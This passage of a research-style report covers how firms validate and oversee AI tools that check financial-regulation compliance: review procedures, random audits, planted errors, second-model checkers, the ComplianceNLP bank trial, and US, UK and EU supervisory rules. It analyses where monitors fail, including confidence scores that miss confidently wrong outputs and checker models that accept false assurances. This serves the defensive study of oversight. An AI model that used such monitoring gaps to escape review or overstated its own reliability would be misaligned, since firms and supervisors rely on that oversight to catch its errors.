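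But the proof concerns a formal version of the rule, written in logic or code, and not the law itself. Tan distinguishes mistakes made in turning the legal text into a formal rule from mistakes made in turning the formal rule into a program. A proof can eliminate the second kind, but no proof can settle whether a formal rule captures a requirement written in ordinary language. Experts can only support the judgment that it does, for example by comparing the two clause by clause or asking a second person to derive the formal rule independently.

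Suppose the formal rule says that a sale is a breach if it takes place fewer than 15 calendar days after the announcement. A computer can prove that the code follows this rule exactly, but the check would still pass the unlawful sale on 17 March. Similarly, if 30 out of 1,000 checks contain coding errors and 20 others misread the law, perfect proofs would remove only the coding errors.

*interwhen* (2026) uses language models to turn written policies into verification programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal specification matches the policy and that its rules do not conflict.

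Hsia and colleagues use a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It helps find contradictions between coded provisions, but it would accept either "15 calendar days" or "15 trading days" because neither creates a contradiction.

Their main example shows another limit. An insurer's capital was 111% of its risk-based requirement, and it had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The solver found that carrying out the plan was the smallest change that would make the insurer compliant. But the coded rule for insurers at that capital level also required two other measures, one involving the removal of a person and the other an approval relating to assets. The listed facts did not mention either measure, and the solver can give missing facts any values that satisfy the formulas, so it could treat both measures as complete. An insurer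 that carried out only the plan might still be in breach.

The combined system scored 100% at correcting cases, compared with 33% for the language model alone. But the solver's own results served as the reference answers, so the perfect score does not show whether the formulas matched the law.

A proof is still useful when the formal rule is short enough for a lawyer to read, because the lawyer can then check one page of rules instead of a long program. If the formal rule is as complicated as the code, the proof saves the lawyer very little work.

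### Signing off a version and validating it again

A signature is useful only if people can later find out what it covered. The record should identify the version of the regulation, the approved interpretation of it, the code, the test results, and the model that wrote the code. Tan recommends also recording which parts AI produced, what evidence the approver consulted, and why they accepted the work.

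The person who signs should look for gaps between the specialists' jobs. A lawyer may approve the legal interpretation while a programmer tests the calculation, and each may assume the other checked whether the company's records identify court-enforced sales. Tan warns that if reviewers check only their assigned parts, nobody checks a requirement that falls outside those parts.

The evidence behind a sign-off becomes outdated when the law, the model or the data changes. How much the firm has to repeat depends on what changed:

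| Change | What experts should validate again |
|---|---|
| An amendment to the rule | The reading, the reference answers and every check that uses the provision |
| New guidance or a court decision | The same, even though the text has not changed |
| A new model that writes future checks | The new checks; existing code keeps its validation |
| A new model that judges cases directly | The whole tool, because any result could change |
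| A change in the company's records | The fields that the code reads and the cases that depend on them |

An amendment can make the old tests misleading. If the exchange lengthens the notice period, correct new code will fail any tests the team has not updated, and the team might mistakenly change the code back to the old rule.

Splitting regulations into compliance units makes updates easier because, as Li and colleagues point out, a firm can change the affected unit without rewriting everything else. The firm still has to test any unit that depends on the changed one.

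Firms also face pressure to update their tools quickly. During the trial of ComplianceNLP, an amendment to Basel III introduced nested conditions that the system handled poorly. A drop in its confidence scores revealed the problem within six hours, and the team fixed it with targeted retraining within 48 hours. But the retrained model is a new version, and retraining that improves results on one amendment can make other results worse. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues fully retrained a larger model on regulatory text, and its F1 score for detecting gaps fell from 86.3 to 81.7. A firm should therefore rerun the full set of tests after an urgent fix, not only the cases that prompted it.

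Statistical evidence is especially likely to stop applying when the model or the cases change. Tan notes that an error bound applies to one version of the model and one population of cases, so 299 error-free results from the old model do not establish a 1% bound for the new one. At ten minutes per case, repeating that audit would take experts about 50 hours. Checks that run as fixed code avoid this repeated work.

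Reusing the same cases takes less work, but it weakens the evidence. If developers correct the tool until it passes all 299 cases, passing shows only that they fixed the errors they knew about. To estimate how often the new version is wrong on other cases, the firm needs to test it on cases the developers have not seen.

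## How human review works once the tool is running

After sign-off, the tool runs on real cases, and staff can't examine each one as thoroughly as the experts examined the test cases. Firms can divide up the checking in several ways, but those that rely on an ordinary queue of alerts cannot find missed violations, because the queue contains only what the tool reported.

| Procedure | What happens | Can it find missed violations? |
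|---|---|---|
| Full review | Staff read every output | Yes, if they compare passed cases with the source |
| Review by severity | Staff read the findings rated as serious | No, because a missed violation has no rating |
| Review by confidence | Staff read the outputs with the lowest confidence scores | Only where the score was low |
| Random audit | Staff re-examine a random share of outputs | Yes, if the sample includes passed cases |
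| Two independent reviewers | Two people judge the same case separately | Yes, unless both misread the rule |
| Judging first | The reviewer decides before seeing the tool's answer | Yes, if the reviewer starts from the regulation |
| Planted errors | The firm adds known errors to the queue | No, but it measures how many errors reviewers notice |
| Second model | Another model checks the output | Only where the two models' errors differ |

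### Reviewing every output

At the bank where Guo and colleagues tested ComplianceNLP, analysts reviewed all the tool's outputs for four months. The tool processed 9,847 regulatory updates and reported 1,243 potential gaps in the bank's policies. The analysts confirmed 1,127 of these and rejected 116, or about one in eleven.

Each of the 12 analysts also worked through eight updates twice, once with the tool and once without it. The two conclusions matched for 89 of the 96 updates. Guo and colleagues do not report which conclusion was right in the other seven. People who see the same update twice may remember their first answer, so two different analysts might have disagreed more often.

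Counts like these don't measure how good the reviewers are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a wrong output, accepts a wrong output, needlessly changes a right one, or escalates a case that remains unclear. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements. A firm can count wrongly accepted outputs only if someone works out the right answer separately, and few firms are likely to do that for every case.

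Full review also tends to become partial. By the fourth month, the bank's analysts were fully re-verifying fewer than a quarter of outputs. They may have chosen sensibly which ones to re-verify, but they chose by habit rather than by a policy that someone could test.

### Choosing what to review by severity

Lonkar gives a rule for when review is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that an output is right, r the probability that it is still wrong after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. Review pays when:

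q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs $20 and 1% of reviewed outputs are still wrong. If an error would cost $10,000, the firm should review any output that is less than 98.8% likely to be right. If an error would cost $200, the threshold falls to 89%. The firm should therefore review an output that is 95% likely to be right if an error would cost $10,000, but not if it would cost $200.

The rule also implies that review is useless when the reviewer shares the tool's misreading. The error rate then stays the same, so r equals 1 − q and the condition can never hold.

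*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. A wrong result about a share sale planned for next week may deserve attention before one about a sale three years ago, because the company can still delay next week's sale. In the paper's tests, ranking outputs this way did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another.

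The software often assigns the severity rating. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed code and documents that contained planted errors. Reviewers that were a different model from the writer rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones. The rating was therefore a weak guide to which findings deserved attention, although some of the "false" findings may have been real defects that nobody had planted.

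A wrong rating can also remove a serious problem from the review queue. In the bank trial, ComplianceNLP's recall was 96.0% for gaps overall but 93.4% for full gaps. The difference presumably includes full gaps that the tool reported as partial. If reviewers read only the most serious findings, they could miss some of these.

Guo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also using features of the rule. Analysts must review high and critical findings whose obligation contains three or more cross-references, as well as all Basel III documents, on which the tool performs worst. Only 11% of the sentences in the researchers' test data had that many cross-references, so a firm could go further and have staff examine every such obligation, including those where the tool found no gap.

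### Why confidence scores miss confident misreadings

Confidence scores can help people notice when a tool is processing unfamiliar material. During the bank trial, ComplianceNLP's confidence averaged 0.62 on documents affected by the Basel III amendment with nested conditions, compared with 0.84 overall, and the drop alerted the team.

They can also separate good outputs from bad ones when a model often fails. The method in *Pinocchio* (2026) put 30% of outputs in a "reliable" group, and all but 27 of those 571 outputs (95.3%) were right. It put 59% in an "unreliable" group, and only 12.1% of those were right. But only about 44% of all the outputs were right, so the method had many bad outputs to find. A firm would probably not deploy a compliance tool that was wrong that often.

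The more accurate a tool is, the fewer errors its scores can help reviewers find. In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, Atri (2026) trained a small language model to judge contract clauses and sent those with middling scores to people. The model decided 98.6% of the test clauses automatically and got 1.15% of those wrong. When it decided every clause with a single cut-off, it got 0.90% wrong. Even if people had judged all the referred clauses correctly, the combined system would have made more errors than the model alone.

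Atri chose the score limits on separate validation data so that no more than 2% of automatic decisions would be wrong. The error rate was 0.17% on those data and about 1.2% on the test. A second version, trained to catch more of the rare positive clauses, made no errors in its automatic decisions on the validation data but got 3.18% wrong on the test. A firm that sets a confidence threshold using past cases should therefore expect it to perform worse on new ones.

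Sometimes a model's confidence score is almost no help in telling correct answers from wrong ones. The system in *Trace2Policy* (2026), which decides appeals against audit findings, gave "high" confidence to 72 of 103 correct decisions and 23 of 36 wrong ones. John and colleagues found that three chatbots answering questions about Indian contract law rated their own confidence at 8.8 to 9.4 out of 10 on average, even though their accuracy fell on cases under newer statutes.

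The most direct evidence comes from another paper titled *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026). Three small models answered questions about company filings, such as how much a figure changed between two years. For each question, Wang generated eight more answers and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong, depending on the model.

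Wang then simulated a firm that could review only a fifth of the answers and chose those with the lowest confidence. The scores came from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words and from its judgment of whether its answer was true. This is the share of confident but wrong answers that each method caught:

| Model | Confidence scores | Signals from inside the model | Random choice |
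|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23–25% | 38–40% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 33–34% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7–11% | 26–30% | 20% |

For these errors, the confidence scores did little better than random choice with two of the models and much worse with the third. A simple classifier that read the model's internal calculations did better but still missed most of the errors. It also needs access to those calculations, which vendors of closed models do not normally give, and its performance dropped when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another. Wang tested no models with more than about 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

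These results make sense because such scores mostly reflect how firmly a model favours its answer. If a model always takes "15 days" in the share-sale rule to mean calendar days, it will write the same code on all eight attempts, with high confidence each time. Its confidence can be lower for a word it has rarely seen, but there is no reason for it to drop when the exchange defines a familiar word in an unusual way. Once the code is running, there may be no score for individual cases, since the date comparison returns only "breach" or "compliant".

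### What a random audit can catch

A random audit does not depend on the tool's opinion of its own work. Suppose a firm samples 5% of outputs and its reviewers recognise a fraction d of the errors they see. Each error then has a 0.05d chance of being caught. If the tool has made k errors, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.05d)^k

| Errors made by the tool (k) | Reviewers recognise all (d = 1) | 60% (d = 0.6) | 30% (d = 0.3) |
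|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 7% |
| 12 | 46% | 31% | 17% |
| 45 | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |

With 45 errors, the firm will probably notice that something is wrong. But on average the audit catches only about two of them if reviewers recognise every error they see, or between one and two if they recognise 60%. The audit can therefore reveal a problem, but the firm still has to trace the cause and search for the other errors.

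This works well for a central mistake in code. In the earlier example of a bank that wrongly exempts 200 small cash payments a day, a 5% audit would almost certainly include some of them on the first day. Once a reviewer recognised one, a programmer could correct the check and rerun it on all the stored payments.

However, the formula assumes that reviewers have a separate chance of recognising each error. If all 45 errors come from one misreading, a reviewer will probably recognise either all of them or none. Suppose the firm's only auditor has a 60% chance of knowing the right reading. The chance of catching the problem is then 0.6 × 90%, or 54%, instead of 75%. A larger sample won't help if the auditor doesn't know the right reading.

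The sample must also include cases the tool passed. Guo and colleagues plan to audit 5% of low-severity outputs once the bank reduces its routine review. If "outputs" means only reported gaps, this audit will find false alerts and wrong ratings but not gaps the tool missed.

### Second reviewers, blind judgments and planted errors

A firm can catch more of the errors in its sample by having two people review each case. If each reviewer recognises 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they recognise 84%. If the firm samples 5% of all cases and 45 of all cases contain an error, the chance of catching at least one error rises from 75% with one reviewer to 85% with two.

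But the firm could use the same staff time to double the sample to 10% with one reviewer per case, which would raise the chance to 94%. Second reviewers are therefore more useful for severe or ambiguous cases than for routine audits. They are especially useful when the two reviewers disagree about what the rule means, because the firm then learns that it needs a lawyer's opinion. To find these disagreements, the firm has to record both answers before the reviewers talk to each other.

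Reviewers are less likely to simply agree with the tool if they judge a case before seeing its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this kind of procedure reduced over-reliance. The reviewer of a share sale, for example, would open the regulation, find the definition of "days", count the days and write down a result before opening the tool's report.

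Reviewers take much longer when they judge a case before seeing the tool's output. The bank's analysts needed 47 minutes for an update on their own and about 15 with the tool, so judging first on every case would remove most of the time saved. Doing this only for the audit sample, where an independent answer matters most, would take much less time.

A firm can estimate d, the missing quantity in the audit formula, by planting errors in the review queue and counting the share that reviewers catch. If it secretly adds 50 errors over several months and reviewers catch 30, the best estimate of d is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. For 45 real errors and a 5% sample, the chance of catching at least one is then between 65% and 81%. The firm must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers accept before someone acts on them.

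The bank's weekly exercises with planted errors could have provided an estimate of d, but Guo and colleagues did not publish the analysts' results.

The kinds of errors a firm plants to test its reviewers also matter. Song's strongest reviewing model caught 58% of planted factual errors but only 21% of omissions. People may find omissions similarly hard to notice, so a firm that plants only wrong dates and names could overestimate how often its staff would notice a missing exception. The firm also can't plant a misreading that nobody there has recognised as a mistake.

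### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can check every output, including passed cases, at low cost and without getting tired. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. These are the shares of errors that different pairs of reviews found:

| Reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice, in separate sessions | 64 of 150 (43%) |
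| Claude Opus 4.6 once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair found more errors, but this may be partly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since one review by GPT-5.4 alone found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed pair found 85 errors and missed 65. If the two models' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96. This was a small study by one author, who did not check the automatic scoring by hand, and the same-model result varied a lot between runs.

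Models from different companies often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean they made errors independently, and 1 would mean they always made them together.

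To see the effect on a compliance check, suppose two models each give the wrong result 8% of the time and their errors have this correlation. The chance that both are wrong is:

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

The second model repeats about 60% of the first model's errors, and a firm that reviewed only disagreements would never see those. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong in 0.64% of cases.

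Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with this formula, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from smaller open models had an average correlation of 0.206, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding weaker models to leading ones made the errors less correlated, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

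These models compared chatbot responses, which is not legal work, so two compliance tools may share more or fewer of their errors.

It is less clear whether choosing a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Among the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study, however, those from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. Shared training data or questions that are hard for every model could explain much of this. Both models in a compliance tool may also receive the same incomplete set of legal texts, in which case neither can account for an exception missing from those texts.

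The checker's errors also depend on the information it is given. Liu and Gao asked models to find security faults in code and gave them notes that supposedly came from another analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. The models often investigated and rejected the false alarms, but they tended to accept the false assurances. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the detection rate for real faults by up to 19 percentage points.

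This pattern is bad for compliance because when a violation is missed, the checker receives an assurance that the case is compliant. Telling the model to treat the notes as unverified claims seemed to help at first, but on new code the improvement was smaller and no longer significant. Having the model verify each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were wrong, worked more reliably. This raised one model's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

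A firm could apply this by giving the second model the regulation and the facts but not the first tool's verdict or explanation. If the models disagree, the firm should send the case to a person, preferably one who hasn't seen either answer. If they agree, the firm can give the case lower priority but should keep it in the random audit.

### How many gaps did both the tool and the staff miss?

People and tools can share errors too, which affects the best-known number from the bank trial. While ComplianceNLP was running, the bank continued its manual process, and staff found 47 gaps that the tool had missed. Guo and colleagues calculated recall from the gaps that at least one of them found:

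1,127 ÷ (1,127 + 47) = 96.0%

This counts a gap only if somebody found it, so the true recall is lower if some gaps escaped both. How much lower depends on what share of the tool's misses the staff caught:

| Share of the tool's misses that staff caught | Gaps the tool missed | Gaps nobody found | Tool's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | 0 | 96.0% |
| 95% | 49 | 2 | 95.8% |
| 90% | 52 | 5 | 95.6% |
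| Half | 94 | 47 | 92.3% |
| A quarter | 188 | 141 | 85.7% |

Guo and colleagues report only the range from 95.6% to 95.8%. They assume that the manual process finds 90% to 95% of all gaps and apply the same rate to the gaps the tool missed. This is valid only if the gaps the tool missed are no harder for staff to find than any others.

Staff probably find a smaller share of gaps than the trial suggests. The tool found 1,127 confirmed gaps, of which the manual process had not flagged 24. This implies that staff had found the other 1,103, or 98%. But that figure covers only gaps that the tool could find, which were probably easier on average. Most of the 47 gaps that the tool missed were in chains of Basel III amendments or in implicit MiFID II obligations. People also find such text difficult, and the experts who labelled the researchers' data agreed least about cross-references.

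Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the tool and the staff may miss the same gaps. They report a weak correlation, 0.18, between the tool's confidence and how hard the gaps were for staff to detect. With 47 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.44. The paper gives a p-value of 0.07, but a correlation of 0.18 in 47 cases would normally give a p-value of about 0.23, so one of these figures may be wrong. More importantly, staff found all 47 gaps, so the sample can't show how many gaps were too hard for both staff and the tool.

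The 96.0% recall is therefore better understood as an upper estimate. Recall of 92% seems quite possible. A figure of 86% is pessimistic, because it would mean that staff missed three-quarters of the gaps that the tool missed, but the trial does not rule it out. A third search could narrow the range. For example, outside specialists could review a random sample of updates, plus extra cases from the Basel III chains, without seeing what the tool or the staff had found.

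### Savings come from reviewing less

Reviewing everything made the tool slightly more expensive than having no tool. Guo and colleagues give these monthly costs, of which the last two are projections:

| Phase | Human review | Software and computing | Analysts | Total | Compared with manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual process | Staff do all the work | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 | |
| Phase 2, the trial | Every output | $11,200 | $37,000 | $48,200 | +7% |
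| Phase 3 | Less review of low-severity findings | $11,200 | $22,000 | $33,200 | −26% |
| Phase 4 | Only critical and major findings | $11,200 | $9,000 | $20,200 | −55% |

Phase 1 was offline development. The bank planned to start Phase 3 in the third quarter of 2026 and Phase 4 in early 2027. Software and computing costs stay the same throughout, so all of the projected savings come from paying analysts for less work. Guo and colleagues say they have not verified how the system performs with less human review.

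This creates a conflict between saving money and keeping the oversight that made the trial look safe. Of the 47 gaps that only staff found, using the manual process, three were critical and 11 were major. The Phase 4 policy of reviewing critical and major findings would not have caught any of these 14, because the tool had not reported them. If the bank ends the manual process, it also loses its only measure of recall.

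Vendors and managers may plausibly argue that the tool will have improved by then, since its estimated recall rose during the trial. But a manager who wants the savings has a reason to accept weak evidence of improvement. Lonkar proposes a useful safeguard in which the firm sets its maximum error rate and review capacity in advance, then looks for a confidence threshold that satisfies both. If no threshold does, the tool is not ready to run without full review, and the firm must not relax the limits after seeing the test results.

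### The case for graduated review

Graduated review means checking some outputs closely and others lightly, based on the harm an error would cause and the evidence about where the tool fails. There is a good argument for it even if a firm wants to spend as much on oversight as before, because analysts can spend less time confirming that routine disclosure policies are adequate and more time tracing chains of Basel III amendments. Full review formally gives every case the same protection, but in practice tired analysts decide which ones to read properly.

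For a tool like ComplianceNLP, a reasonable version would have these parts:

- Staff search for gaps themselves, without the tool's answer, when a rule is new or has three or more cross-references.
- Staff review all findings that the tool rates as critical or major.
- A second model checks everything else, and staff examine the disagreements.
- Staff redo a random sample of all updates from the original text, including updates for which the tool reported no gap.
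- Planted errors measure how many mistakes the reviewers notice.

The random sample is cheaper than it may sound. The bank handles about 2,400 updates a month, so the manual process costs about $19 per update. This table shows the projected cost of Phase 4 plus the cost of a blind audit. The figures rest on three assumptions: the projection does not already include such an audit, the tool misses 12 gaps a month (about the rate that staff observed), and auditors recognise 60% of the gaps they see.

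| Updates redone by hand | Extra monthly cost | Remaining saving compared with manual work | Chance of catching at least one missed gap in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 55% | 0% |
| 5% | $2,250 | 50% | 31% |
| 20% | $9,000 | 35% | 78% |

The bank could therefore redo a fifth of its updates and still keep well over half of the projected saving. If it redid 5%, it would probably go a month without catching a missed gap, and someone could easily mistake that for evidence that there were none.

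The audit results should also affect how much of the tool's work staff review. If an auditor finds a missed gap, the bank should look for its cause, rerun the affected cases and return to full review for that kind of rule until the cause is fixed. It should reduce review only if a fresh blind sample supports it, and for one kind of rule at a time, since good results on SEC disclosures are little evidence of how the tool will do on Basel III. The bank needs to keep enough staff who can do the work by hand. It has committed to moving affected analysts to more valuable compliance work instead of cutting jobs, which would at least keep them available if it has to expand review again.

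## What supervisors and laws require

A bank that saves money by reviewing less of a tool's work is still responsible for obeying the rules. If it fails to make a required report of small cash payments, it has broken the reporting rule, whether a clerk, a vendor's product or a language model made the mistake. Supervisors in the United States, the UK, the EU and Hong Kong all start from this principle, but they differ in how closely they expect a firm to check its tools and whether a person must review each result.

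### How firms and managers answer for a tool

American brokerage firms must follow the rules of FINRA, the industry body that oversees them. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, with written procedures and a qualified supervisor for each type of business. The firm keeps final responsibility. In 2024 FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that uses a model in its supervisory system should have procedures covering the model's accuracy and reliability.

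A reasonably designed system can still make mistakes, so one missed violation does not prove that a broker breached Rule 3110. The broker would find it harder to defend a tool whose recall nobody had measured.

FINRA can also discipline individual supervisors. A 2022 FINRA notice explains that chief compliance officers are liable under Rule 3110 only if the firm gave them supervisory duties and they failed to carry them out reasonably. A broker that asks its chief compliance officer to approve a tool's interpretation of the rules should therefore record whether the officer is only giving advice or is also supervising the tool's use.

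The UK goes further in attaching duties to named people. Under its senior managers regime, each senior manager at a bank or large investment firm has a written statement of responsibilities, and one of them usually answers for compliance. The regulator can act against a manager if it shows three things:

- The firm broke a rule.
- The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
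- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

A case about ordinary software shows what "reasonable steps" can mean when a supplier is involved. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that its IT supplier, a company in the same group, was ready. A head of compliance who accepted a vendor's accuracy figure without seeing tests on the bank's own rules could face similar criticism.

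Personal liability gives managers a reason to ask for evidence, but it may also make them too cautious. According to the Bank of England's summary of its roundtables, deployment may have been slow because firms wanted to be able to demonstrate fully that they met supervisors' expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was desirable.

### A gap in the US model risk guidance

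US bank regulators have long published advice on "model risk", the potential for harm when a bank bases decisions on a wrong or misused model. On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no such theories behind its design or use.

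The table applies these definitions to parts of a compliance tool. The agencies have not published a classification of their own for such tools.

| Part of the tool | Does the guidance apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that turns a rule into code | No | It is generative AI |
| Share-sale check that the model writes | Apparently not | It compares dates by fixed rules |
| Language model that judges each case directly | No | It is generative AI |
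| Statistical model that scores payments for signs of money laundering | Yes, if it is complex enough | It turns data into quantitative estimates |
| Small non-generative model that labels sentences as obligations or permissions | Unclear | The guidance includes non-generative AI, but a label may not be a quantitative estimate |

The guidance therefore appears to cover neither a language model that writes rule code nor the code it writes. The finished check only subtracts one date from another, so it seems strained to argue that statistical theory underlies the code's design just because a statistical model wrote it.

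Excluding rule-based software makes sense when a person has chosen how to interpret the law and can explain that choice. When a language model has chosen the interpretation, the main risk is that the code misapplies the law, and simpler code does not reduce that risk. The exclusions can also leave only part of a product covered. Guo and colleagues' ComplianceNLP, for example, uses a smaller model to extract obligations and a generative one to classify gaps, so a bank might apply the guidance only to the extraction.

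The gap has less practical effect than it appears to, because the guidance isn't binding even on the models it covers. The agencies wrote that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) version, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), specifies that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Supervisors can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

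Excluded tools also remain subject to a bank's ordinary risk management. The Federal Reserve expects each bank to determine the right controls for them through its own governance, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that the tools still fall under the general expectations that apply to banks. Banks lack an agreed account of what good validation of such a tool involves. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many of the concerns about AI by themselves.

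A bank could still follow much of the guidance. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to force a change. It treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others. It also recommends validating vendors' products and looking for assumptions that several models share. In compliance tools, these would include the definition of "controlling shareholder".

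The guidance on outcomes analysis is hard to apply to compliance tools. Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with what later happened, as when a bank compares predicted loan defaults with actual ones. After most compliance checks, no later event shows whether the tool was right. A share sale that the tool wrongly passed looks the same a year later, unless someone has investigated it.

In the UK, by contrast, banks covered by the PRA's model risk policy, SS1/23, should consider applying relevant parts of it to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if those methods are not models. A date comparison might still be too simple to qualify, but a large set of interacting rules could. How the policy applies to language models is less settled. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of how it applies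 to generative models, their prompts and the systems that retrieve text for them.

In April, *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced that the US agencies would seek the industry's views through a request for information "in the near future", covering generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned in July, and searches in late 2026 found no sign that the agencies had issued it.

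### What US examiners ask about human oversight

Regulators question banks about these tools even without specific rules. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), a Quartz article, relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination. Examiners ask how the bank structures human review, who can step in when a system fails and whether anyone can shut it down. According to the report, they have mostly been gathering facts and have not required particular practices.

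Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, who together supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The OCC then addressed the gap more directly with a framework for its examiners, issued on 4 November and announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The framework is about the AI that banks already use; "super intelligence" is the term a recent executive order adopted for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) notes that the April guidance covers only non-generative and non-agentic systems, so the new framework is more relevant to generative and agentic ones.

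Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the two forms of oversight that the OCC's framework distinguishes. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right level of oversight depends on factors such as the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible and how many cases it handles.

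A bank that uses a tool to write code must decide which output needs approval. A lawyer could approve the share-sale code once and an officer could then monitor the results, or an officer could approve every result. A large number of cases makes individual approval expensive, which favors the first option, but it also multiplies the harm from a misreading, which favors the second.

The OCC wants banks to rank tools by what could go wrong instead of by how advanced they are. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same logic, a short piece of code that automatically freezes payments may need tighter controls than the language model that wrote it. The OCC's approach partly makes up for a gap in the April guidance, under which the same code would probably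 escape attention because it is simple.

An officer who monitors only the alerts will not see violations the tool missed. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank that followed this suggestion would check cases the tool had passed, although the summary does not mention such a check.

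The framework creates no new duties for banks. Nearly all of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. The OCC itself used AI to help prepare the document, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved.

American politicians and regulators disagree about whether this light approach is enough. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. That request was about AI risks, especially in cybersecurity, but the same policies would affect an examiner who found weak review of a compliance tool.

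### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight more directly. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it requires the provider, usually the developer, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
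- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Most tools that interpret financial regulation are probably not high-risk under the Act. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. The list exempts fraud detection from the credit category and has no category for checking a firm's own compliance. A tool that compares Basel III with a bank's policies, or the date of a share sale with the date of its announcement, fits none of the listed uses.

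Some compliance tools come closer to fitting the list. It includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, which could cover software that searches traders' messages for misconduct. A check that rejects loan applicants under an affordability rule might count as assessing creditworthiness. The classification depends on what the firm uses the tool for, not on whether the vendor calls it "compliance software".

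The Act also leaves unclear whether the generated code is itself an AI system. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined. A language model helped define the rules in the share-sale check, but the code does not infer anything when it runs. The more natural reading is that the model is an AI system and the check is not, though a firm that used both for a high-risk purpose would be unwise to rely on that distinction.

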